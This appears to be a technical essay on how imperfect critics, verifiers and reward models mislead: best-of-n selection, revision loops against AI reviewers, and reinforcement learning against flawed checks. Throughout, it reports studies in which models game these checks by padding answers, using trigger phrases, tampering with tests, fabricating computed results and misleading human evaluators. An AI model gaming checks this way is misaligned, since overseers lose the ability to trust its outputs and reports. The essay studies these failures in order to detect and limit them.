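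To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than for the logarithm. For the two larger models, √(ln M) predicted the peak significantly better than ln M on clean labels.

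The experiment confirms that more comparisons help only slowly. It is less useful for choosing K, because the researchers found each peak from the gold scores, which an ordinary user does not have. The theory gives ln(rM) instead, but nobody knows r for a real set of prompts, and a tenfold error in r changes the recommended number of candidates about tenfold.

### What the average leaves out

Overoptimization curves show the average quality of the selected outputs, but a user usually wants to know whether one particular output is correct. The average can keep improving while the risk of selecting a worthless output grows. In the earlier example, quality and error are normal with equal variance. If each output also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a worthless one that has a quality of −1 but always wins, going from 16 candidates to 100 raises the winner's average quality from 1.21 to 1.51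 and the chance that the winner is worthless from 1.6% to 9.5%. That added risk might be acceptable when choosing many short answers for a chatbot, but not when choosing one proof to build on.

A gain of 0.9 means only that the larger reward model scores the selected answers higher, and both models may overrate the same answers. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the gap between what human raters choose and what they really want.

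The probability that a single output is correct, given its score, is the precision at that score. In the first example, a winning proof that scores 95 has a 90% chance of being correct whether it came from 25 candidates or 5,000, and a winning proof that scores 100 is always wrong. A user who knows only that the proof won among 5,000 candidates has to use the average precision over winners, which is 0.6%.

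Random samples measure precision at the top poorly because they contain few top scores. A sample of 1,000 labelled proofs has a 37% chance of including no fooling error at all. Experts can grade far fewer proofs if they grade only the winners of searches run at the size the user intends. With 1,000 candidates per search, they would read only 50 winning proofs and find about 33 of them wrong. If all 50 were correct, the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong winners would be about 6% for searches of that size with that generator and critic.

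## Revising until the critic has no more objections

A generator that only draws more candidates learns nothing about the critic, because it writes each one without access to the critic's verdicts on earlier ones. Most authors instead read the objections, revise the same text and resubmit it, and many AI systems now do this automatically. The critic's responses can show the generator both what is wrong with the work and which flaws the critic misses.

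### Why feedback matters more than the number of submissions

Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis, where each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones on the same data. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied machine learning competitions, where a leaderboard scores contestants' lists of predicted labels against hidden answers. If every label is 0 or 1, a contestant who knows nothing about the task can submit many random lists, keep those that score at least 50%, and build a final list from their majority vote at each position.

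By luck, each of these lists matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 500 random lists, the final list would score about 58%, while the best of the 500 would score about 52.4%. On new data, both would be right half the time. The vote needs only one more submission than best-of-500, but it uses all 500 scores to build a new list instead of just picking the best one. With k submissions and n labels, the inflation grows roughly like √(k/n) for the vote and √(ln k / n) for the best single list.

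An analyst can do the same thing by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. Their analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out records, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new ones. The held-out set was a fixed critic, and by checking attributes against it, the analyst had fitted the classifier to its chance patterns.

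### A bound on how far the score can mislead

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a limit that covers both kinds of search. Suppose the critic's error on any output fixed in advance averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then the final output's score overstates its quality, on average, by at most

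σ√(2I)

Here, I is the mutual information, in nats, between the critic's errors and the generator's choice of final output. It measures how much the chosen output reveals about the errors. If the choice doesn't depend on the errors, both I and the average overstatement are zero.

The proof uses a trade-off that also appeared with light-tailed errors and KL divergence. Raising the average error of an output by Δ takes at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. The average of Δ² over the possible final outputs therefore can't exceed 2σ²I, so the average of Δ can't exceed √(2σ²I).

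| Procedure | Most information about the errors | Limit on average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One output, no feedback | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 20 | ln 20 = 3.0 nats | 2.45σ |
| Up to 20 drafts, plain rejections, stop at the first pass | ln 21 = 3.0 nats | 2.47σ |
| 20 rounds, one bit each | 20 ln 2 = 13.9 nats | 5.27σ |
| 20 rounds, a grade from 0 to 7 each | 20 ln 8 = 41.6 nats | 9.1σ |
| 20 rounds, 50 bits of comments each | 1,000 ln 2 = 693 nats | 37σ |

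Best-of-20 chooses among 20 outputs, so its choice can carry at most ln 20 nats of information about the critic's errors. If those errors are independent and normal, the critic overstates the chosen output's quality by 1.87σ on average, not far below the limit this implies. In revision, twenty one-bit answers from the critic can lead to 2^20 final outputs, or about a million, so the result could be as overrated as the best of a million candidates.

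Plain rejections reveal much less if the generator stops at the first draft that passes. Until then, it has seen only rejections, so each draft depends only on how many came before it, and the generator could have written all 20 drafts in advance. The critic determines only which draft passes first, or that none does, so there are 21 possible outcomes.

Dwork and colleagues apply similar counting to yes-or-no checks. Suppose the critic has a 0.001 probability of passing any given wrong draft fixed in advance. If it gives no feedback beyond rejection, the chance that a wrong draft passes within 20 rounds is at most 20 × 0.001, or 2%. If the critic also identifies which half of the proof is at fault, the number of possible next drafts doubles every round. After ten rounds, the upper limit on the chance that a wrong draft passes exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

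All these figures are upper limits, and a revision loop may fall far below them, because only information about the critic's errors counts. A long comment that correctly identifies a false lemma mostly provides information about the proof. The bound also applies only if the generator starts with no information about the critic's errors. That condition may not hold when the generator and the critic are the same model, since they may share misjudgments before the first round.

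### Critics that answer sparingly

Russo and Zou also show that the total information is at most the sum of what each round reveals, so a user can set a limit and stop when the sum reaches it. Adding noise to the answers reduces what each round reveals, which allows more rounds. Without noise, the worst-case error in their model can grow like the square root of the number of rounds, but with suitable noise it grows like the fourth root.

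Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The maximum error then grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Dwork and colleagues' method compares a model's accuracy on the training and held-out sets. The analyst receives the training figure if the two are close, and otherwise the held-out figure with noise added. After a fixed number of these corrections, the method stops answering. It prevented the false 63% in their simulation and still let the analyst find real patterns in a second one.

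People often overfit to a leaderboard less than the theory allows. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had shown little overfitting. They suggest that contestants who use the leaderboard only to check for clear improvements already behave roughly as the Ladder would make them.

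But sparing answers are less helpful to someone revising a proof. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) notes that a bare verdict shows a model that its proposal is wrong but not why, and that earlier work using such verdicts got limited improvement. Written objections can reveal the most about the critic, but they also help most in fixing the work.

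### Repaired flaws and hidden flaws

Suppose a referee objects that step 4 of a proof doesn't follow. The author can prove the step or rewrite the passage to make the gap harder to see. Either change may satisfy the referee.

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and the critic has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. On the first reading, 180 correct proofs and 80 wrong ones pass. The generator then revises the other 740 until they all pass. If the 20 correct proofs among them stay correct, the final precision depends on how many of the 720 wrong ones the generator actually repairs.

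| Share of rejected wrong proofs repaired | Correct at the end | Wrong at the end | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 380 | 620 | 38% |
| 50% | 560 | 440 | 56% |
| 75% | 740 | 260 | 74% |

Every proof eventually passes, so the final pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, and precision equals the share of proofs that are correct after revision. Revision helped in all three cases, since only 20% of the proofs were correct at the start. A pass on the first reading was right 69% of the time, and a final pass is more reliable than that only if the generator repairs more than about 68% of the wrong proofs. That share can't be measured from the critic's verdicts, because the critic passes both the repaired proofs and the ones that are still wrong.

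The 80 wrong proofs that passed at first were never revised. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a case study of models that edit code for drawings, warns that a false pass ends the loop too early. It also recommends measuring the accuracy of a verifier's verdicts separately from the quality of its feedback, because a verifier can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Proof systems that revise until they pass

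Some proof systems require several passes because a false pass ends the search, while a false rejection only adds another round. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes such a system for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A verifier writes a report on each solution, a review step removes mistaken objections, and the generator revises. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. The paper says that the verifier rarely misses critical errors, but gives no measured miss rate.

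*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Three versions of the Nemotron model write 384 proofs of a problem, and each proof gets 16 independent judgments. The system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16. If none qualifies, the system selects up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, attaches up to eight written critiques to each, and has the three models write 192 revisions.

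Like repeated grading, repeated readings help only with errors a verifier makes by chance. Suppose a verifier misses an ordinary flaw in 20% of readings, and 2% of wrong drafts contain only a flaw it can never detect. Five readings cut the chance of missing an ordinary flaw to 0.03%, but a draft with only an undetectable flaw passes every time, whether it gets five readings or 16. If the generator can't solve the problem and each new draft has the same 2% chance of containing only such a flaw, a wrong draft passes within ten attempts about 18% of the time. Critiques could make this more likely, because they steer revisions away from the flaws the verifier can detect.

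Requiring unanimity also rejects some correct work. A correct proof that passes 95% of independent readings has only a 44% chance of passing all 16. This is less of a problem with revision than with a single check, since the proof can be resubmitted in the next round.

A verifier inside the revision loop is a poor way to measure how well the loop worked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) lets a model revise its proof up to seven times, stopping early if it gives its own work a perfect score. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, proof quality rose with the number of revisions allowed. But the system's own final verifier graded the proofs, by majority vote over 32 analyses, and it may share the generator's blind spots.

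Aletheia and QED both revise their proofs, but their results differ. Of the passes that humans graded, fewer than a third of Aletheia's on the Erdős problems were technically correct, while all of QED's were correct. On another set of research problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a majority of expert assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions. None of these results isolates the effect of revision.

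The clearest evidence that objections lead to real repairs comes from a critic that checks every step formally. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) asked models to prove claims about whether programs are equivalent. Across 1,000 combinations of model and task, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% without feedback to 79.7% when models could revise using the verifier's error messages. The models turned 125 of the 159 proofs that reached the right conclusion through a rejected step into accepted proofs. Rewording a bad step does not get it past a formal checker, so nearly all of the gain should be real.

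### Papers revised against AI reviewers

Reviewers of scientific papers have no such exact test. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how much revision can raise a paper's score without improving the science. Their system rewrote recent preprints for up to eight rounds in response to an AI reviewer's comments. It could change the framing and explanation, but not the methods, experiments, proofs or results. Across three reviewer models, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of ten.

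On a subset of papers reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite after a single round of comments added 0.33 points, while the full loop added 1.53. One paper's score rose from 3 to 6. Three of the reviewer's six criticisms disappeared and the other three became milder, although the revision had resolved none of the six.

The criticisms became more severe in 31.6% of rounds. Papers with concrete gaps in their experiments still gained, but their scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) revised 984 language-processing papers for ten rounds, using the same open model as reviewer and editor. They found that the method works only in some scenarios, and overall scores rose for 36% of the papers.

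Better presentation can be a real improvement. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, first searched for review criteria that predicted citations, then had a model rewrite papers to score well on them without changing the results. Human experts preferred the revised paper to the original 79% of the time. That is good evidence that the revisions read better, but they don't make the papers' findings more likely to be true. A higher score after this kind of revision may be a fair grade for the writing but misleading if read as a grade for correctness.

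In an older experiment, human and model grades diverged. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three people graded each version without seeing the exchange between author and judge. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores for its later essays rose.

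When GPT-3.5 scored the essays without seeing the earlier exchange, its grades stayed close to the human ones. So using a model as the judge can't by itself explain the inflation, which depended on the repeated exchange. A judge that rereads its own earlier comments isn't strictly a fixed critic, because its standard can drift during the conversation.

### Checking revisions with a critic that gave no comments

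The simplest way to tell whether revision has fixed flaws or hidden them is to show the revised work to a critic whose comments the generator never saw. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 machine learning papers, 25 of which a conference had rejected. Over five rounds, their system edited the code, ran new experiments and rewrote each paper in response to an AI reviewer that had no memory of earlier versions. At each paper's best revision, that reviewer's score had risen by an average of 1.16 points. The average score from a second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, rose by 0.65 points.

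If the two scales are comparable, a little over half of the gain carried over to the second reviewer. Some of the first figure, and perhaps of the second, is luck, because the best revision of each paper was used. Vats and colleagues also found that the system resolved 128 of 150 objections about execution, such as missing comparisons or weak evidence, but only 2 of 18 about novelty or significance. This loop could make real repairs, such as running a missing experiment, whereas Yang and colleagues restricted theirs to changes in presentation.

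For pass-or-fail critics, the user can estimate how many of the revised outputs are correct. If the unseen critic passes a share s of them, the share that is correct is about

(s − f) / (t − f)

where t and f are the unseen critic's own rates. Take the case above in which the generator repaired half of the rejected wrong proofs, leaving 560 correct and 440 wrong. An unseen critic with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would pass 504 of the correct proofs and 44 of the wrong ones, or 54.8% of the total. The formula gives 56%, the true share. A proof that passes this second check is 92% likely to be correct.

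This works only if the hidden flaws are no harder for the second critic to find than the flaws used to measure f. If the second critic misses 30% of the hidden flaws, it will pass 63.6% of the revised proofs, and the formula will give 67% instead of the correct 56%. This is a serious risk when both critics are language models. Yang and colleagues found that revisions made to please one reviewer model also raised scores from others. A human specialist, or a formal check where one is possible, is less likely to share the first critic's blind spots.

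A person can also check whether the objections that disappeared were resolved. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), researchers took 22 pairs of original and revised papers, separated the comments that recurred after revision from those that didn't, and checked whether the revised papers had addressed the issues. This takes less time than refereeing each paper from scratch, but it can't find flaws that the first critic never mentioned.

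Objections that remain also need checking, because the critic may be wrong. In *LLM-REVal*, most of the human-written papers whose scores stayed relatively low over up to six rounds of review were about limitations or risks. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and a conference had accepted several of them. An author who kept revising until such a critic had no more objections might have to weaken a sound paper.

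## Generators trained against the critic

Training against a critic changes the generator itself, whereas revision changes only one piece of work. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the generator writes several outputs for each problem, the critic passes or rejects each one, and the training program makes the generator more likely to produce outputs like those that passed. This reinforces outputs with errors the critic missed as much as correct outputs.

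Suppose a critic passes every correct output. Before training, 40 of the generator's 100 outputs are correct, and 2 of the 60 wrong ones also pass. After training, 45 are correct, and 45 of the 55 wrong ones pass.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that pass | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 2 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs that fail | 58 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 42% | 90% |
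| Precision of a pass | 95% | 50% |
| Miss rate f | 3.3% | 82% |
| Likelihood ratio t / f | 30 | 1.2 |

The generator has improved a little, but a pass has lost nearly all its value as evidence. This is adversarial Goodhart for a pass-or-fail critic. The critic applies the same rule as before, but f rises because the generator now makes the kinds of mistakes the critic misses. Rewarding whatever passes is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it.

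A user who trusts the rates measured before training will badly overestimate how many outputs are correct. If t is 1 and f is still 3.3%, a pass rate of 90% implies that 90% of all outputs and 99.6% of passing outputs are correct, but the true figures are 45% and 50%. The miss rate f also differs between generators that never trained against the critic, but training can push it close to 1 within a few dozen steps.

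### Random errors mostly slow learning

Whether f rises depends on the kind of errors the critic makes. Errors are random if every wrong output has the same chance of passing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* what training does in this case. The difference t − f sets the direction of learning and much of its speed. If t is larger than f, correct outputs do better than average, so training makes them more common. If t equals f, training favors neither correct nor wrong outputs, and a pass is no longer evidence of correctness, because t / f is 1. If t is smaller than f, wrong outputs take over.

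No kind of error passes more often than another here, so the generator can't raise f. Rad and colleagues predict that such errors delay learning without changing where it ends. In their experiments with a small model writing Python, learning reversed when t fell below f. But real training runs have a limited budget, so a delay can still lower accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, models in these experiments scored 20.8 with clean tests. With t − f at 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes.

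Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, inverted test results at random while training Qwen3 8B on basic Python exercises. In their main experiment, they inverted the results for all of the model's attempts at a problem at once. Inverting 20% of these groups lowered performance by less than one point on average, though the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting 30% lowered it by about two points. The losses are small because most groups still push the model in the right direction. An inverted group pushes it in exactly the opposite direction, so inverting 20% leaves 60% of the original push (80% minus 20%), and inverting 50% leaves none. Performance had already dropped substantially at 40%.

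Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of rewards inverted, although the theory predicts slower learning at that level.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so their main results don't cover a critic with permanent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with judge models, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. These were single runs, and the judges differed in the number and kind of errors they made.

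### Errors that the generator can trigger

Most real critics make systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the output, such as a phrase, a format or a number close to the right one. A generator can learn to produce that feature. If 5% of its wrong outputs have the feature and only those pass, f is 0.05, and training that raises the share to 90% raises f to 0.9.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with long decimal sums, where a program can check every answer. They trained two small models against critics with deliberate errors. One critic accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. Its miss rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of 500, and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. By then almost every output passed, and the models can learn only when some outputs pass and others fail.

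Other critics passed any output that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy leveled off at 64.3% when the word was a polite opening. When it was a word associated with program code, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean critic. In that case the models learned not only to use the word but also to write code for the sum and make up its result, instead of doing the arithmetic.

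Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. They could mostly explain the outcome by how often the untrained model produced the trigger and whether its outputs containing the trigger were correct more or less often than its other attempts.

| Trigger at the start | Outputs with it are better than average | Outputs with it are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
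| Common | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Spreads during training, then plateau | Fades, with little effect |

By comparison, the critic's initial miss rate is a poor guide to how training will end. When the researchers halved the range of accepted answers, so that the critic passed only answers that erred on one side, it missed fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse. The one-sided range apparently taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

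Systematic rejections of correct work did less damage in these experiments. A critic that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to add text that confused the language detector. A generator gains by avoiding wrongful rejections and by finding wrongful passes, so training tends to make wrongful rejections rarer and wrongful passes more common.

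Generators also find errors that experimenters did not build into the critic. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that tended to approve stock opening phrases. After a generator was trained against it, 94% of the outputs consisted of one such phrase. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted. The change can also happen gradually. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend.

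Training can reinforce an error only if the generator sometimes produces it. In one surveyed study, models could pass by tampering with their tests, but only two of eight learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. Stronger generators may find such exploits more easily, so a critic that a weak model could not fool may fail against a stronger one.

### Leaky tests that did no harm

Training against a critic with permanent blind spots sometimes does no measurable damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 basic Python problems. Rewards came from the original tests, about three per problem, in one version and from a separate set of about 105 per problem in the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times.

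The version with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training. On held-out problems, it scored only 0.20 points lower on the larger set, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. The proportion of rewarded programs that failed the larger set showed no upward trend. Two other small models gave similar results. So the reward overstated the model's ability, but f did not rise as it had with the built-in triggers.

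According to Zhang, training selected errors the model already made and taught it no new ones. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the problems where errors kept passing, and a search of the rewarded errors found no sign of deliberate tricks. The errors were also specific to particular problems. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one problem helps little on the next, unlike an opening phrase that fools a judge, which works on any problem.

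In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the larger set, so training still encouraged only wrong programs in those groups. On held-out problems with leaky tests, the first version improved 1.6 points less than the second, but five problems accounted for most of the difference, which did not replicate cleanly. Zhang limits the claims to small models and short training, though the errors did not grow when the number of steps doubled.

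Even errors that a generator can't trigger may lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced reference answers in mathematics with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the reference answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

### When the wrong share of passes grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition under which passes become less reliable during training. They assume that the critic is fixed and passes every correct output, and that training proceeds in very small steps.

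The condition uses three groups of outputs: correct ones, wrong ones that pass and wrong ones that fail. For each group there is a direction in which changing the generator's parameters raises the group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions c for correct outputs, h for missed errors and r for rejected outputs, and let q be the share of passes that are wrong. Then q grows exactly when

(h − c) · (c − r) + q‖h − c‖² > 0

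The first term measures what Moya and colleagues call leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour missed errors, the wrong outputs that pass the critic, over correct ones. For example, rejected proofs may sound hesitant, correct ones confident, and wrong proofs that pass even more confident. Training the generator to sound more like its correct proofs would then also move it towards the wrong ones that pass. If missed errors instead resemble rejected outputs, leakage is negative, and the same changes favour correct outputs over missed errors.

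The second term is the effect of missed errors on their own growth. Missed errors are rewarded in proportion to their share of the passes, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. Errors that have begun to spread can therefore spread faster.

If a generator's only parameters are one adjustable number for each group, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so errors spread only if they already make up more than half of the passes. In the example that opened this section, only 2 of 42 passes were wrong at the start, so this simple generator would have lost those errors during training. They could take over in the example only because learning to produce correct outputs also helped the example's generator produce errors that pass.

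The number of correct outputs can increase even as errors make up a growing share of passes. In the opening example, correct outputs rose from 40 to 45 because the pass rate rose so much. They fall when the growing share of errors outweighs the gain from more passes. In one of the paper's simulations, correctness rose throughout when 10% of passes were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the beginning when half were.

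Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The critic checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the critic would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the critic passed 99.4% of answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. That makes f about 99.4% too, so a pass was worthless as evidence.

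The setup made the exploit very easy to learn, and half of the passing answers in the initial mixture were already wrong. The experiment proves that training can make a pass worthless, but provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### What the critic's record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that such a failure can't be detected from the critic's own record of the training run, even when that record includes every problem, output and verdict, along with the generator's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

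If 90 of 100 outputs pass the critic, all 90 may be correct, or only 45. The training program used only the critic's verdicts, so it would have run the same way and left the same record in both cases. An alarm based on that record will therefore go off equally often whether or not any passes are wrong.

Knowing that some of the passed outputs are wrong doesn't help identify which ones. For any rule that uses the record to decide whether a particular passed output is correct, there is a possible truth, consistent with every verdict, under which the rule gets that output wrong at least half the time. The record also isn't enough to correct training safely, because swapping the labels "correct" and "missed error" leaves it unchanged, while a training change that would have removed errors now removes correct work.

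These are worst-case results, and they allow for possible truths that nobody would take seriously. A person who sees that most outputs have become empty can tell that something has gone wrong, but only by knowing what a correct answer looks like, which the verdicts did not supply. The proof matters most where wrong outputs look like right ones, as with research proofs and philosophical arguments. In those cases, the pass rate could be rising because the generator has improved or because it has learned the critic's blind spots, and more verdicts from the same critic won't show which.

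In the digit experiment, a correction based on the true labels of a quarter of the outputs that passed the critic raised correctness to 95.2%, so a modest amount of outside information can make a large difference.

### What an audit can predict

Outside information can also come before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of decisions by programs that allow or block requests. Each request has ten features, and only 124,416 combinations are possible, so the researchers could compute exactly which features a decision depended on. A model had to name those features, and its true quality was high if it named them and no others.

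One critic checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowers the score on this check, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to pad its lists. In one example from late in training, it named eight features when three had decided the case. After 150 steps, the critic's score was 0.940, but true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same model on the exact measure instead raised true quality to 0.871.

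The researchers also tested the critics on explanations of known quality. They tested the rule-based critics before training, but the judge model only after the first set of runs. They measured how often a critic gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, which they call the selection error, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. A perfect critic has a selection error of 0, and one that ranks at random has 0.5.

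| Critic | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0 | 0.871 |
| Are the named features enough? | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Judge model | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The critic that checked only the stated decision gave nearly every output full marks, so the generator had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The judge model's scores were too high early in training, and the researchers informally expected the generator to exploit this. In the single run they tried, the judge did no measurable harm. The later audit fits that result, since it found that the judge seldom ranked explanations wrongly and scored slightly too low on average.

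Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the padding before they ran the experiment, although they did not timestamp the prediction. They fitted their formula for the size of the damage after the first set of runs. The formula multiplies the selection error by the share of training steps in which scores differ, with a steeper slope for critics that score too high. When they repeated the padding experiment in ten settings on other software and hardware, true quality ended below that of the exact-measure control in all ten, and clearly so in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Their audit is therefore better at identifying dangerous critics than at predicting how much harm they will do.

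Such an audit finds only the errors in its test material. The critic would have looked safer if these researchers had not included padded explanations. Zhang's audit drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The results predicted well which problems would produce rewarded errors during training (rank correlation 0.80). Sampling from the generator finds mistakes it already makes, while designed examples can also cover mistakes it might learn.

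### People as critics

Human judgment can suffer in the same way. For years, the standard way to train chatbots was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the generator trains against a reward model that stands in for human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this made wrong answers harder for people to catch. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

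| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but correctness barely changed. Since t can't exceed 1, approving an answer from the generator trained on the task-specific reward model multiplied the odds that the answer was correct by at most 1.5, compared with at most 2.4 before training. The generator had trained against a reward model rather than these people, but the same errors got past them as well. After training, its wrong answers contained more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

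Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the passages at all. The generator therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and was rewarded for sounding convincing. When they gave the generator and the reward model the full text, used a newer generator and made some smaller changes, accuracy in one of the three settings rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the new generator but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

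In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts long texts. They had withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long sources.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its measurements still describe what happened to those evaluators. They also doubted that cut-off text explained most of the effect on programs. Their work undermines the claim that ordinary training has this effect by default. Human miss rates rose when the generator could not learn the task and the reward model could not check it. Training improved accuracy when the generator could learn to do the work honestly and the reward model could recognize honest work.

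### Tests that cost something to game

Economists have modelled tests that people can manipulate, and in many of these models a good result still has some value. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study people who differ both in the quality a test is meant to measure and in how easily they can inflate their results. As the stakes rise, everyone inflates more, and differences in results increasingly reflect skill at gaming the test.

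In a simple model, the score equals quality plus the stakes times gaming skill, where quality and skill are independent and have the same variance. With stakes of 1, each extra point of score goes with half a point more quality on average. With stakes of 3, it goes with a tenth of a point, and the gain keeps shrinking as the stakes rise but never reaches zero. If better gamers tend to do worse work, however, a higher score can indicate lower quality.

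The stakes depend partly on how strongly the user reacts to the score. Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022) that a decision-maker can gain by committing in advance to give a score less weight than seems warranted. Suppose quality and gaming skill each have variance 1, and people inflate their scores in proportion to the weight. A decision-maker who uses the best weight for the scores that come in settles at a weight of 0.68, with an average squared error of 0.32. Committing to 0.59 reduces inflation enough to lower the error to 0.29. Ignoring the scores would give an error of 1.

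In *Test Design under Falsification* (2022), Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta consider an examiner who chooses a test expecting people to falsify what goes into it. Setting the passing mark above the quality the examiner needs can help. Suppose acceptable work has a quality of at least 50, and a pass is worth enough that anyone will fake up to 10 points to get one. With a passing mark of 50, everyone with a quality of at least 40 passes. With a mark of 60, only those with at least 50 do. Acceptable candidates below 60 must now fake their results to pass, but a pass again shows that the work is acceptable.

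This works because faking gets harder as the distance to the passing mark grows. A generator in training may not face that difficulty. In the digit experiment, copying the hint was easier than doing the task, so a stricter demand on the last two digits would have changed nothing. The closest equivalent is a penalty on KL divergence, which increases as the generator moves away from its original behaviour. Using an exploit in every output takes about 14 nats of divergence if it originally appeared in one output in a million, but only 2.3 if it appeared in a tenth of them.

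## Keeping a pass informative

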